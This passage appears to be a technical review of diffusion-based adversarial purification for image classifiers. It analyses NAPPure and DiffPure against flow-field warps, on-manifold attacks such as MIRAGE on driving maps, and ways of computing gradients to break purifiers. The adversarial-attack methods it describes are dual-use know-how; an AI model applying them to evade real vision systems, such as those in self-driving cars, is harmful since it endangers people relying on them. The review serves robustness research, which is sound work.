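| None | 95.11% | 1.56% | 96.68% | 0.00% | 75.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training on flow fields | 91.60% | 19.72% | 74.22% | 14.25% | – | – |
| LM | 93.16% | 8.79% | 84.96% | 13.09% | 67.97% | 17.97% |
| DiffPure | 89.26% | 21.88% | 89.26% | 23.06% | 69.92% | 7.81% |
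| NAPPure | 93.36% | 51.37% | 84.38% | 48.24% | 68.35% | 21.48% |
| NAPPure, joint | 93.75% | 37.37% | 87.30% | 25.39% | – | – |

NAPPure more than doubles DiffPure's accuracy on the two small datasets. With 512 images the standard error is about 2 points, so those gaps can't be due to chance, though NAPPure's 3.5-point lead over LM on ImageNet could be.

DiffPure did far better against additive perturbations, with an accuracy of 60.74% on GTSRB (limit 24/255), 79.10% on CIFAR-10 (8/255), and 46.88% on ImageNet (4/255). Nan and colleagues also tested blurs and occluding patches. DiffPure's accuracy was lowest against flow fields of the four attack types on every dataset.

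The flow attack may have been harder to resist, so these contrasts don't isolate the assumption of additive noise as the cause. Adversarial training doesn't make that assumption, since each network here trained on the type of attack it would face. Its accuracy was still much lower on flow fields than on additive perturbations, at 14% against 35% on CIFAR-10 and 20% against 48% on GTSRB. DiffPure's accuracy fell by a larger factor (3.4 and 2.8, compared with about 2.4 for adversarial training), so the explanation that Nan and colleagues favour may account for some of the drop.

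The pattern across datasets only partly matches the one-dimensional model. Nan and colleagues find NAPPure's advantage clearer on GTSRB and attribute this to the importance of sharp shape boundaries in traffic signs. But under flow fields, NAPPure scored 29 points higher than DiffPure on GTSRB and 25 points higher on CIFAR-10, where shapes are much less regular. The gain on CIFAR-10 may be nearly as large because the larger displacements there gave objects outlines that no natural object has.

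Published figures for the baselines vary widely. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* reports 87.50% accuracy for LM under stAdv on CIFAR-10, almost the same as its clean accuracy of 87.89%, and 12.89% for DiffPure. Nan and colleagues report 13% for LM, lower than for DiffPure, while Nie and colleagues reported 55.0% for DiffPure. The evaluations used different displacement limits and gradients. The stAdv attack on LM treated the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients, so it may have been too weak to reveal LM's errors. The same doubt applies to NAPPure until someone attacks it with exact gradients through all 500 rounds.

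### Whether the warps were diffeomorphisms

Nan and colleagues don't say whether their flow fields fold. Their settings allow a check, which follows here as a new calculation and not as a finding of theirs. It assumes that the limits are in pixels and apply before the smoothing, and that the filter's weights add up to 1. (The paper's formula puts displacements between 0 and 1, but limits of 1.2 and 3 only make sense in pixels.)

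Let L be the limit. The displacement drops most steeply if the attacker sets it to +L everywhere on one side of a line and to −L on the other. When the filter moves one pixel across that line, its central column of weights, with total w₀, switches from +L to −L. The smoothed displacement therefore changes by

2 · w₀ · L.

| Dataset | Limit L | Filter size | w₀ | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
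| GTSRB | 1.2 | 9 × 9 | 0.267 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet | 1.2 | 29 × 29 | 0.266 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 5 × 5 | 0.292 | 1.75 |

On GTSRB and ImageNet, the displacement can't drop by a whole pixel between neighbouring pixels, so no two neighbours in a row can swap places. Both components of the displacement may change at once, which raises the bound on the change to about √2 × 0.64, or 0.9. This is still below 1, so the warps pass the Lipschitz test for invertibility. With smooth interpolation between pixels, they are diffeomorphisms, apart from any content that leaves the frame.

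On CIFAR-10 the bound allows folds. In the worst case, neighbouring pixels at positions 0 and 1 have displacements of +0.88 and −0.88, so they take their colours from positions 0.88 and 0.12, in reverse order. An attacker wouldn't need to aim for this, because setting every component to +3 or −3 at random would swap, on average, three or four of the image's roughly 2,000 neighbouring pairs. Attacks like APGD tend to push many values to their limits, so many of the CIFAR-10 warps probably fold, though confirming this would require inspecting the flow fields.

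The GTSRB and ImageNet results are therefore the closest thing to a test of purification against diffeomorphic attacks, though nobody designed them as one. DiffPure's accuracy was 22% on GTSRB and 8% on ImageNet. But a filter of 1.5 pixels still permits fairly fine wiggles, so these results are weaker evidence about the broad, gentle warps that a slowly varying velocity field produces.

### How much the flow estimate contributes

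Besides the flow field, NAPPure differs from LM in taking 100 times as many steps and in not limiting its changes to 8/255. Nan and colleagues varied the weights λ₁ and λ₂ on GTSRB under the flow attack, and their results help to separate the effects of these differences. The table gives robust accuracy for some of these weights.

| Weight on reconstruction, λ₂ | λ₁ = 0 | λ₁ = 0.01 | λ₁ = 0.1 | λ₁ = 1 | λ₁ = 10 |
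|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 46% | 46% | 45% | 48% |
| 1 | 49% | 55% | 29% | 6% | 4% |
| 5 | 44% | 57% | 46% | 6% | 4% |
| 100 | 38% | 40% | 52% | 53% | 7% |

With λ₂ at zero, the flow field has no influence on the image, and the purifier only makes the image more probable. Accuracy still reached 45% to 48%, compared with 57% for the best combination, which uses the flow field. At the right of the table, the penalty on displacement is so heavy that τ stays near zero. The reconstruction term then keeps x close to the warped image, and accuracy falls to between 4% and 7%, not far above the 1.6% of an undefended classifier in the main test.

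The low figures on the right support the third view. They show that a purifier preserves the damage if it must reproduce the submitted image without a flow field. The top row is evidence against this view, because making the image more natural, with no model of the warp, recovered most of what NAPPure recovered.

Nan and colleagues chose the weights using attacks computed on the classifier alone, and the table appears to come from the same procedure. An adaptive attacker might do much better against plain likelihood ascent than against the full method. Until someone measures that, the best available estimate of the flow field's contribution is about ten points. Part of the 43-point gap between LM and NAPPure in the main results may come from LM's limit on pixel changes.

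### What the method needs to know, and what it costs

NAPPure has to know the type of attack. The version in the main results received the right formula for each one, with weights tuned for that attack and dataset. The joint version chains all four types (flow field, blur, patch and additive perturbation) and gives each a learned weight w between 0 and 1:

f̂(x) = w · f(x) + (1 − w) · x.

A weight of zero switches a type off. An intermediate weight on a flow field lays the warped picture over the unwarped one, like a double exposure, which no warp alone would produce, instead of making the warp smaller.

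When the purifier did not know the attack type, accuracy under the flow attack fell from 51% to 37% on GTSRB and from 48% to 25% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is only 2.3 points above DiffPure's, which could be due to chance. The joint version did best when the attacker combined all four types at reduced strength on GTSRB, with 54.49% accuracy against 37.10% for plain NAPPure and 30.00% for DiffPure. Neither version has a formula for attacks outside the list, such as a change of colour.

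Nan and colleagues tested NAPPure against attacks of varying strength, but only for patches and blurs. On GTSRB, accuracy under patch attacks fell from 85% to 68% as the patch grew from 5 to 9 pixels wide. They report no such test for flow fields, and no test of whether people could still recognise the warped images. The lack of a recognition test matters most on CIFAR-10, where the 3-pixel limit is about a tenth of the picture's width.

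Clean accuracy fell by under 2 points on GTSRB but by 12 on CIFAR-10, compared with 7 for DiffPure. One would expect this if the purifier sometimes misidentifies an unusual but genuine shape as a warp. Raising λ₁ would make such errors rarer but leave more of a real warp in place.

Speed is another weakness. Each round runs the diffusion network forwards and then backwards to get a gradient, and the backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. Five hundred rounds therefore take about as much computation as 1,500 forward passes, whereas the original DiffPure needs 100 at t* = 0.1. Fewer rounds can work nearly as well. Against patches on GTSRB, accuracy was 72.3% after 200 rounds and 74.2% after 500, but it fell to 60.7% after 1,000, which Nan and colleagues attribute to over-optimising the perturbation's parameters. The lowest loss therefore doesn't give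 the best label, and an engineer has to tune the number of rounds as well.

Within the same framework, the purifier could estimate a smooth velocity field v instead of τ and penalize roughness rather than size. This might ease some of these problems. A field with a few dozen coefficients has far fewer unknowns than 2,048 separate displacements. The warp it generates also has a known inverse, so the purifier could unwarp the submitted picture directly by following −v instead of redrawing it. This purifier would suit diffeomorphic attacks, but it couldn't represent the folds that ordinary flow fields permit.

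### Training the classifier on warps

If engineers know that attackers will use flow fields, they can train the classifier on images deformed by such fields instead of using purification. Two studies from 2020 suggest that this gives better results than the 14% and 20% in NAPPure's comparison. Both studies used flow fields that may fold.

Xia and Li (2020), in *Improving Resistance to Adversarial Deformations by Regularizing Gradients*, trained two CIFAR-10 networks on warped images from a seven-step gradient attack. Under a 20-step version of the attack, accuracy rose from 10.5% to 66.3% for one network and from 7.2% to 67.9% for the other, while clean accuracy fell from about 90% to about 83%. Under a version of stAdv, which searches differently, they were only 48.6% and 50.3% accurate, so they had partly adapted to the search procedure used in training.

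Xia and Li therefore proposed a method that needs no attack during training. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · ‖∇_τ L(x(id + τ), c)‖², taken at τ = 0.

The penalty is the squared gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the displacements, so training favours networks whose loss changes little when pixels move slightly. At its strongest setting, the penalty gave an accuracy of about 69% under stAdv and 60% under the 20-step attack. Adding training on warps raised these to about 76% and 68%.

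*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) reports that a network trained on stAdv was 65.3% accurate under that attack on 100 ImageNet classes. The paper also introduces PAT, which trains on any image close to the original under LPIPS, a distance that compares a network's internal activations for two images. On CIFAR-10, one version of PAT was 64.5% accurate under stAdv, about 11 points more than direct training on that attack, but only 71.6% accurate on clean images.

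The size of the permitted warp probably explains much of the difference in results between these studies. Xia and Li allow 0.01 but don't state the unit. If their coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the picture, that would be 0.16 pixels, compared with 0.8 for stAdv and 3 (before smoothing) for the CIFAR-10 attack on NAPPure. The adversarial training in the NAPPure comparison was also weak. It reached 35% on additive perturbations, while the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's collection reached 75% under the same limit. NAPPure has therefore not yet been compared with the strongest adversarially trained classifiers.

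### A purifier for unrestricted attacks

In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose another method that they say works without knowing the type of attack. It is meant to stop both additive perturbations and unrestricted attacks, in which a generative model produces the adversarial image with no limit on pixel changes. They argue that both kinds of image lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, so small changes to the pixels can restore the right label.

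The gradient-free purifier first blurs the image by replacing each pixel with an average of its neighbours. A diffusion model trained to sharpen low-resolution pictures then restores the detail in 15 steps. The purifier computes no gradients, which makes it fast. It takes 0.07 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, while DiffPure takes 0.6 seconds on the same hardware.

Dai and colleagues tested two unrestricted attacks. AdvDiff steers a diffusion model towards images that fool the classifier, and DiffAttack alters a real photograph by changing its internal representation in a diffusion model. The table gives robust accuracy, with the best version of their purifier in each case.

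| Attack | DiffPure | Blur and sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff, CIFAR-10 | 21.6% | 37.7% |
| AdvDiff, ImageNet | 24.8% | 43.1% |
| DiffAttack, ImageNet | 59.2% | 66.4% |

The improvement still leaves most AdvDiff images misclassified, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that unrestricted attacks remain harder for their purifier than additive ones. Their other tests all used additive perturbations. In the white-box tests, the attacker could compute gradients through the sharpening model but not through the blur. Simple steps like blurring can lose most of their effectiveness once an attacker accounts for them. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), for example, accuracy with JPEG compression fell from 40.0% to 8.3% under an adaptive additive attack on pages read by AI agents.

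They tested no rotations, flow fields or diffeomorphisms, so their evidence for "unrestricted" does not cover warps. There is little reason to expect the design to work on warps, because it is meant to keep the shapes in an image and replace the fine detail, and a smooth warp changes the shapes. A blur that averages evenly in all directions leaves a shifted edge centred where the attacker put it, and the sharpening model then redraws it there. A simple blur likewise left at least half of the stAdv images for CIFAR-10 misclassified, though those flow fields may fold.

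## Whether staying on the data manifold explains why attacks survive

A purifier moves images towards the data manifold. If a smoothly warped photograph is already on the manifold, the purifier has nothing to correct and the attack survives. This explanation is hard to test, partly because researchers use "on the manifold" in three different senses.

### Three senses of "on the manifold"

An image can be on the data manifold in three senses, and a warped image can satisfy one and fail another. In the first sense, the image belongs to the true distribution of photographs, so a camera could have recorded it. In the second, the purifier's own model rates the image as probable, but that model learned from a finite set of images and can be wrong about others. In a third, looser sense, an altered image stays on the manifold if it keeps its meaning, so that a person would give it the same label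 as the original.

| Warp | Natural? | Probable under the model? | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat's ear moves by half a pixel | Yes | Very likely | Yes |
| A round traffic sign gets a dent, and the model has seen only undented signs | Yes | No | Yes |
| The top of a handwritten 4 closes until it is a 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The edges of a tower block ripple | Rarely | Depends on the training images | Yes |

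The entries are judgements, not measurements. Dented signs exist, but a model trained only on round signs might remove the dent. The altered 4 is now an ordinary 9, so a classifier that labels it a 9 is correct.

DiffPure's output depends only on the model's probabilities, and a warped image can survive even if it is less probable than the original. By the earlier posterior argument, moving a 20-pixel edge by half a pixel gives the warped image an advantage of about 93 nats over the original at t* = 0.1. If it were 10^20 times less probable than the original, it would lose only 46 of those nats and should still usually survive. Survival is therefore weak evidence that an attack is on the manifold, since a change can also survive by remaining clearly detectable through the noise.

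### Natural and unnatural warps

The natural warps are known exactly for one dataset, FONTS. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built it in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces. Shearing or rotating a FONTS letter a little further, within the permitted ranges, produces another possible FONTS image. These warps are diffeomorphisms of the plane, apart from any content that leaves the frame. When they searched this known manifold for images that fool a classifier, they found transformed versions of the original letters.

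Nobody has such a recipe for photographs, but changes of viewpoint provide part of one. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, use the projective maps that arise when a camera moves:

u′ = (h₁₁u + h₁₂v + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + 1)
v′ = (h₂₁u + h₂₂v + h₂₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + 1).

Their attack is additive and uses these maps only to vary the images on which it computes gradients. A projective map keeps straight lines straight. A line in the new picture has the equation a·u′ + b·v′ + c = 0, and multiplying by the shared denominator gives a linear equation in u and v, which describes a line in the old picture. Mild projective maps are also diffeomorphisms, so an attacker could search over the eight numbers h to get a diffeomorphic attack that imitates a change of viewpoint.

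Most smooth warps bend lines. A smooth invertible map that keeps every line straight must be projective, and the positions of the four corners determine all eight parameters of a projective map. If such a map fixes the corners, it therefore moves nothing. The random diffeomorphisms of Petrini and colleagues fix the whole border, so any that moves part of the image bends some lines. The same is true of any diffeomorphic attack that fixes the border.

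A photograph with bent lines can still be natural. Cats have few straight lines, and wide-angle lenses bend the edges of buildings. In an image 32 pixels wide, bending a line by half a pixel moves it by less than 2% of the width. Real scenes also have depth, so when the camera moves, nearby objects shift more than distant ones, and no single projective map describes the change. Natural variation therefore includes more than projective maps, though it covers only a small part of all smooth warps.

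Interpolation leaves a second trace, which is uneven blur. If the pixel columns in a patch of an image alternate between light and dark, shifting the patch sideways by a fraction a of a pixel multiplies the contrast between them by |1 − 2a|. A shift of 0.3 pixels leaves 40% of the contrast, and a shift of 0.5 leaves none. A warp that varies across the image therefore blurs some places more than others, in a pattern that follows the flow field. Blur in ordinary photographs usually has other causes, such as poor focus or movement.

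NAPPure provides indirect evidence that some warped images are improbable. Nan and colleagues' purifier recovered many of the correct labels on warped traffic signs just by raising the images' likelihood, even without a model of the warp. The flow fields in that test were probably invertible. However, a purifier can also raise the likelihood of clean images, because they aren't at the peaks of the model's distribution either. The result would be evidence against the manifold explanation only if warped images started out less probable than clean ones.

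### A measurement that would decide it

To find out, one could compare the denoising errors of clean and warped images. For an image x and noise of strength σ, the error is

e(x, σ) = E‖D(x + σn; σ) − x‖²,

which is the likelihood term in Nan and colleagues' objective at a single noise level. They give every noise level the same weight. To get a likelihood in nats, one has to include all noise levels and divide each error by σ³. For an image x, its warped version y and a perfect denoiser,

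log p(x) − log p(y) = ∫ [e(y, σ) − e(x, σ)] / σ³ dσ.

A one-dimensional example confirms this. If the data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance v, the best denoiser multiplies its input by v/(v + σ²). The error for a value at distance d from the mean then exceeds the error at the mean by σ⁴d²/(v + σ²)². Dividing this difference by σ³ and integrating over all σ gives d²/(2v), which is exactly how much lower the log density is at that value than at the mean, in nats.

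The example also shows that the range of noise levels matters. NAPPure uses noise levels between 0.4 and 0.6. If v is 0.25, that range accounts for 20% of the difference in log probability, but if v is 0.01, as it is for fine detail that natural images rarely contain, it accounts for only 3%. A study that used the same range could therefore miss most of what makes a warped image unusual.

The experiment would compare each clean image with three altered versions: an adversarial warp, a random warp of the same size and smoothness, and a half-pixel shift of the whole image. The shift controls for interpolation, which blurs the image. Blur removes detail that the denoiser would otherwise have to guess, so it may lower the denoising error and make a warped image appear more probable than the original. Low denoising error can be misleading, since a plain grey square is very easy to denoise but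 looks nothing like a typical photograph.

If neither warp lowered the log probability by more than the shift did, the manifold explanation would hold for that model. If both did, distorting shapes would itself make images less probable. If only the adversarial warp did, the attacker's choice of warp would be responsible for the larger drop. Because the result is in nats, one could also compare it with the advantage that the submitted image gets from the data term to predict whether DiffPure would undo the warp.

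One search in October 2026 found no published comparison of this kind, which is weak evidence that none exists. The closest measurement is by Stutz and colleagues, who studied additive attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3. For each adversarial example, they looked for the nearest point on the manifold. On FONTS, they did this by adjusting the transformation parameters, and the nearest point was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image almost straight off the manifold. On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, they approximated the manifold with each image's 50 nearest neighbours and found the same pattern. Someone could apply this method to flow fields, at least on FONTS, where a warp that bends the strokes should lie at a measurable distance from every permitted transformation.

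### On-manifold errors as generalisation errors

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are simply generalisation errors, the mistakes that a classifier makes on new images from the distribution it was trained for. They define an on-manifold adversarial example of an image with label y as an altered version x̃ such that

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

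Here p is the true distribution, so y is still the most probable label for the altered image x̃. If p can produce x̃, a large enough test set would contain images like it, and the classifier would get them wrong too.

To test this, Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked them with both an ordinary additive attack and an on-manifold attack. The on-manifold attack used a generator, a network that turns a short code into an image, and changed each number in the code by at most 0.3. As the training set grew, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together, while the success rate of the additive attack hardly changed. The link between test error and on-manifold attacks was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. Stutz and colleagues suggest that their generator's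 pictures of clothing weren't close enough to real ones.

If a warped image is natural and has kept its meaning, a purifier has little basis for changing it, even with a perfect model of natural images. The error is in the classifier, so engineers would have to fix the classifier. Stutz and colleagues did this by training on the worst shift, shear, scaling and rotation they could find for each image, which improved accuracy on ordinary test images more than training on random transformations did. They did not test a purifier, so the claim about purification is an inference from their results.

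*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) treats ordinary test errors as the strongest kind of adversarial example. If a classifier has learned to associate sharks with the sea, it may misclassify a photograph of a shark lying on sand. Nobody has altered the photograph, so a purifier has no perturbation to remove.

A low test error doesn't rule out on-manifold attacks, because it is an average. A classifier that fails on one natural image in a thousand is 99.9% accurate, but an attacker can search for the images it gets wrong. Engstrom and colleagues found that the worst rotations and shifts reduced accuracy far more than random ones. On-manifold mistakes can be called generalisation errors, but an attacker can still make them happen far more often than they would by chance.

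### Attacks through a diffusion model

If the manifold explanation is right, other attacks with natural-looking output should also survive purification. Many such attacks now use diffusion models, and Alotaibi and Ahmed list eighteen diffusion-based attacks on image classifiers. Some alter the diffusion model's internal representation of a real image, while others use the classifier's gradient to steer the generation of a new image.

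An image from a diffusion model can still be unnatural. Collins and colleagues point out that steering by an ordinary classifier can produce an image almost identical to the one the model would have made without steering. The small difference is then an additive perturbation that the attacker introduced during generation. To discourage this, they rotate, crop or otherwise transform the image before computing the classifier's gradient, which averages out fragile pixel patterns. They also steer towards images that combine features of the true and the wrong class, which makes the output more varied but the correct label less certain.

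*Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (Xue, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) directly tested the link between realism and survival. Its attack, Diff-PGD, is a version of projected gradient descent. At each step it adds noise to the current image, denoises it with a diffusion model, computes the classifier's loss on the result, and uses the gradient to update the current image rather than the denoised one. No pixel value in the updated image may differ from the original by more than 16/255.

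The attack produces a perturbed image and a denoised version of it that looks more realistic. Xue and colleagues computed both against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and then passed them through a diffusion purifier. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded on five classifiers.

| Classifier after purification | Ordinary PGD | Diff-PGD, perturbed image | Diff-PGD, denoised image |
|---|---|---|---|
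| ResNet-50 (the one attacked) | 35% | 88% | 72% |
| ResNet-101 | 18% | 38% | 36% |
| ResNet-18 | 26% | 36% | 37% |
| WideResNet-50 | 20% | 32% | 36% |
| WideResNet-101 | 17% | 28% | 36% |

Xue and colleagues explain the results by saying that purification removes out-of-distribution changes, such as those made by ordinary PGD, but not in-distribution ones. Their ResNet-50 figures don't fit this explanation well, because the noisier image survived more often than the realistic one. A simpler explanation is that Diff-PGD computes its gradients through a process much like the purifier, so it selects changes that survive such a process, whether or not they look natural.

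Results on the other four classifiers support the manifold explanation slightly more. The realistic images did about as well as the noisier ones on two and better on two. But both kinds of image came from the same search through a diffusion model, so comparing them with ordinary PGD still can't separate the effect of realism from that of adaptation to the purifier. The attack starts from additive perturbations, so these results aren't direct evidence about warps.

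### MIRAGE and altered driving scenes

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, apply a similar idea to self-driving cars. Their attack, MIRAGE, targets a network that maps the road and its boundaries from six cameras on the car. MIRAGE searches for changes in shadows, wet patches and road texture that make the map wrong. It does not compute a flow field, so it tests the manifold explanation without testing warps.

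MIRAGE encodes the real pictures as numbers, changes the numbers slightly, adds noise, and runs the last 6 of 20 denoising steps. The diffusion model receives the true road layout as an extra input to keep the layout from changing. MIRAGE then computes the mapping network's loss on the resulting pictures and uses gradients to improve the changes. It repeats this process 30 times. An optional term in the loss steers the pictures towards a description such as "a road with shadows".

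Wang and colleagues tried to remove real boundaries from the map in 100 scenes and to add false ones in another 100. MIRAGE cut the average number of detected boundaries from 8.14 to 3.44 in the removal test and raised it from 8.97 to 10.89 in the injection test. They then applied three defences to the attacked pictures: JPEG compression, a median filter (which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood) and DiffPure. The percentages below, calculated from the published counts, show how much of each attack's effect the defences undid.

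| Attack | JPEG | Median filter | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive PGD, removing boundaries | 54% | 81% | 80% |
| Printed patch, removing boundaries | 66% | 87% | 84% |
| MIRAGE, removing boundaries | 19% | 36% | 33% |
| MIRAGE, adding boundaries | 7% | 31% | 77% |

The removal results fit the manifold explanation. DiffPure undid most of the additive attack's effect but only a third of MIRAGE's. The injection results are harder to explain, because DiffPure undid about three quarters of the effect even though the pictures came from the same diffusion model under the same limit. Generating an attack with a diffusion model is therefore not enough to make it survive.

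DiffPure itself seems to have little effect on how many boundaries the network detects. The patch attack provides a rough check, because it failed to inject boundaries and left the count almost unchanged at 8.91, and after DiffPure the count was 8.96. A general drop in detections would help against an injection attack and hinder recovery from a removal attack, but it probably doesn't explain why DiffPure undid more of the injection attack. The size of the change to the picture doesn't explain this either, because the injection attack made the larger change. By the published signal-to-noise ratios, it changed pixel values by about 12 levels out of 255 on average (root mean square), compared with 8 for the removal attack.

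Wang and colleagues suggest that DiffPure smooths away the boundary-like features that the injection attack has to draw, but leaves the shadows and textures that hide real boundaries. This is plausible, but they did not measure how probable either kind of picture is under DiffPure's model. MIRAGE also shares a weakness with Diff-PGD as a test of the data-manifold explanation, because its search includes adding noise and denoising, and so may favour changes that survive those steps.

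Two other findings suggest the attack exploits weaknesses the network already has. The mapping network missed at least one boundary or lane divider in 97.5% of about 6,000 unaltered test samples, although most of these errors were minor. Among 150 of the worst samples, a route planner using the map drove off the road in up to 28% of cases, depending on the type of error, compared with 52% under MIRAGE's removal attack. This fits Stutz and colleagues' view that on-manifold attacks find more of the mistakes a network already makes.

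Wang and colleagues also copied two of MIRAGE's patterns onto a closed road in chalk. One made a lane divider vanish from the map, and the other produced a false pedestrian crossing, so real scenes can cause these errors. But the copies were coarse, and the researchers did not report a comparison with arbitrary chalk marks, which might also have confused the network.

### When a warp changes the true label

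An attack fails if it changes the image so much that the classifier's new label is correct. This is rarely a concern for additive perturbations of 8/255, but it matters more for on-manifold attacks, because the data manifold contains every class and an attacker who moves far enough along it will reach another one. Stutz and colleagues guard against this by training a separate generator for each class, so the generator for 5s should produce only 5s. They acknowledge that their generators only approximate the true manifold, and some of the resulting characters are irregular.

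MIRAGE's injection attack shows how hard it can be to tell whether a network has made a mistake. The attack rewards pictures in which the mapping network detects a boundary at a chosen place, which leads the diffusion model to draw boundary-like features. If a person would also see a kerb there, the network's detection is correct. Wang and colleagues asked two vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, whether the pictures looked real. The models rated 80% to 84% of MIRAGE's pictures as realistic, compared with 97% to 99% of unaltered ones. Wang and colleagues did not ask the models where the road ended, and no people took part.

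*AutoFFS* (Friedrich, Bieder and colleagues, 2026) uses adversarial deformations to change the true class on purpose. To help surgeons plan facial feminisation surgery, it shows what a patient's skull might look like if it were female. The method deforms a three-dimensional scan of the skull until a group of classifiers predicts the other sex.

The flow field comes from a coarse grid of 32 × 32 × 32 control points. Moving a control point displaces the area around it, and cubic B-splines, a standard kind of smooth curve, fill in the displacements between points. The loss penalizes how quickly the displacement changes from place to place and how sharply it bends. These penalties make folds less likely, but Friedrich and colleagues don't claim that the warps are invertible. The attack has to fool six classifiers at once by a wide margin, and it leaves the back of the skull in place.

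The attack worked on every skull in the test set, even against two classifiers that were not used in the search. Friedrich and colleagues then showed 80 skulls, half of them deformed, to 11 people and asked them to identify the sex of each. The raters correctly identified the sex of 81% of the real skulls. For the deformed skulls, they chose the original sex in 37% of cases and the sex the attack targeted in 63%.

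If the deformation had made no difference to people, they would have chosen the original sex about 81% of the time. If it had changed the apparent sex completely, they would still have chosen the original about 19% of the time rather than never, because they also make mistakes on real skulls. They chose it 37% of the time, which is roughly 70% of the way from the first figure to the second. Counting only changed predictions would give the attack a success rate of 100%, although in most cases people agreed with the classifiers' new answer.

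The deformed skulls also moved towards the distribution of real skulls of the other sex without reaching it. Friedrich and colleagues measured the distance between groups of skulls using the internal features of a classifier that the attack had not targeted. Real male and female skulls were 56.8 apart, and deforming the male skulls reduced this to 10.3. Two halves of the real female group were only 0.24 apart. The small sample of 30 deformed skulls may explain part of the remaining distance, but the gap suggests that a deformation can change what people see and still leave the image unusual.

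The restrictions seem to have made the changes meaningful. Without the control grid and the penalties, the same attack produced noise-like patterns. When the attacker used only one classifier, about 71% of predictions changed instead of all of them. Meaningful changes are a problem for attacks on purifiers, because requiring a warp to be both smooth and effective can push the attacker towards changes that a person would also recognise as a different class.

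The risk that a warp changes what an image shows depends on the size of the warp and the kind of image. A displacement of half a pixel won't turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, but handwritten digits are less safe, as ADef's altered 4 showed. Most attack papers rely on a numerical limit, such as ADef's three pixels. Nan and colleagues define the permitted warps as those that leave the meaning unchanged, but enforce this only by limiting the displacement. Even stAdv's human study did not ask people to name the objects.

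Unnoticed label changes make purifiers look worse than they are. If warping changed the true class of 10% of images, a perfect classifier would score only 90% against the original labels, and the other 10% would be mistaken for attacks that survived purification. To correct for this, researchers could ask people to label each warped image on its own and count the attack only if most of them gave the original label. They would also need people to label the clean images, because people mislabel some 32-pixel photographs even without warping.

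## Whether the reported robustness holds against attackers who know the defence

Although a warp that changes the true label makes a purifier look worse than it is, researchers have repeatedly overrated diffusion purifiers because they tested them with weak attacks. Nie and colleagues measured about 70% accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under additive perturbations of up to 8/255. Later attacks lowered this to between 42% and 48% when the purifier runs once per image, and to 17% when any error in ten runs counts as a success for the attacker. None of these re-evaluations used guaranteed diffeomorphisms, so they are relevant to warps mainly for what they show about attacking a purifier.

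### Gradients through a long computation

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) names three obstacles to computing gradients through a diffusion purifier: the computation is long, uses a lot of memory and involves randomness.

At t* = 0.1, DiffPure runs a network with tens of layers 100 times, so the gradient has to pass back through thousands of layers, each of which rescales it. Over a thousand layers, shrinking the gradient by 1% at each layer would leave about 1/23,000 of it, while enlarging it by 1% at each would make it about 21,000 times larger. Exact backpropagation also needs every layer's output, and storing these outputs for all 100 runs takes an impractical amount of memory. Attackers have worked around these problems in four ways.

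- BPDA, in its simplest form, runs the purifier normally but treats it as the identity function when computing gradients, as if it returned its input unchanged.
- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.
- A surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory.
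- Checkpointing stores only the image after each step and recomputes the layers of one step at a time on the way back. The gradient is exact, but every step runs twice.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) shows that DiffPure's measured accuracy depends heavily on the attack and how it computes gradients. Under projected gradient descent with averaged gradients, DiffPure was 74.38% accurate when the gradients came from the adjoint method and 46.84% accurate when they came from a surrogate process. BPDA left it at 81.45%. AutoAttack, designed mainly for deterministic classifiers, left it at 63.60% even with surrogate gradients.

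Inaccurate gradients can even make a harmful defence look useful. Lee and Kim also tested SODEF, a defence without a diffusion model, on a classifier that was 53.69% accurate under AutoAttack. SODEF appeared to raise accuracy to 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but exact gradients showed that it lowered accuracy to 49.28%.

Kang and colleagues combined checkpointing with an additional loss,

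L_dev = E[ α(t) · d(x_t, x′_t) ],

where x_t is the image at time t as noise enters, x′_t is the image at the same noise level during denoising, d is a distance and α(t) a weight. Maximising this loss pushes the denoising away from the path by which the noise went in. It also supplies a gradient at intermediate steps, where there are fewer layers to cross. They report that DiffAttack lowered robust accuracy by over 20% on CIFAR-10 and over 10% on ImageNet compared with earlier attacks.

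### Averaging over random runs

Because DiffPure's gradient changes from run to run, attackers usually average it over N runs, a method called expectation over transformation:

g = (1/N) · Σ ∇L(f(P_i(x)), c).

Here P_i is the purifier with its i-th set of random numbers. Averaging keeps what the runs have in common and shrinks the rest by a factor of √N. Suppose the gradients all have the same length and any two of them have a cosine similarity of ρ. The cosine similarity between the average and the true mean gradient is then about

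√( ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N) ).

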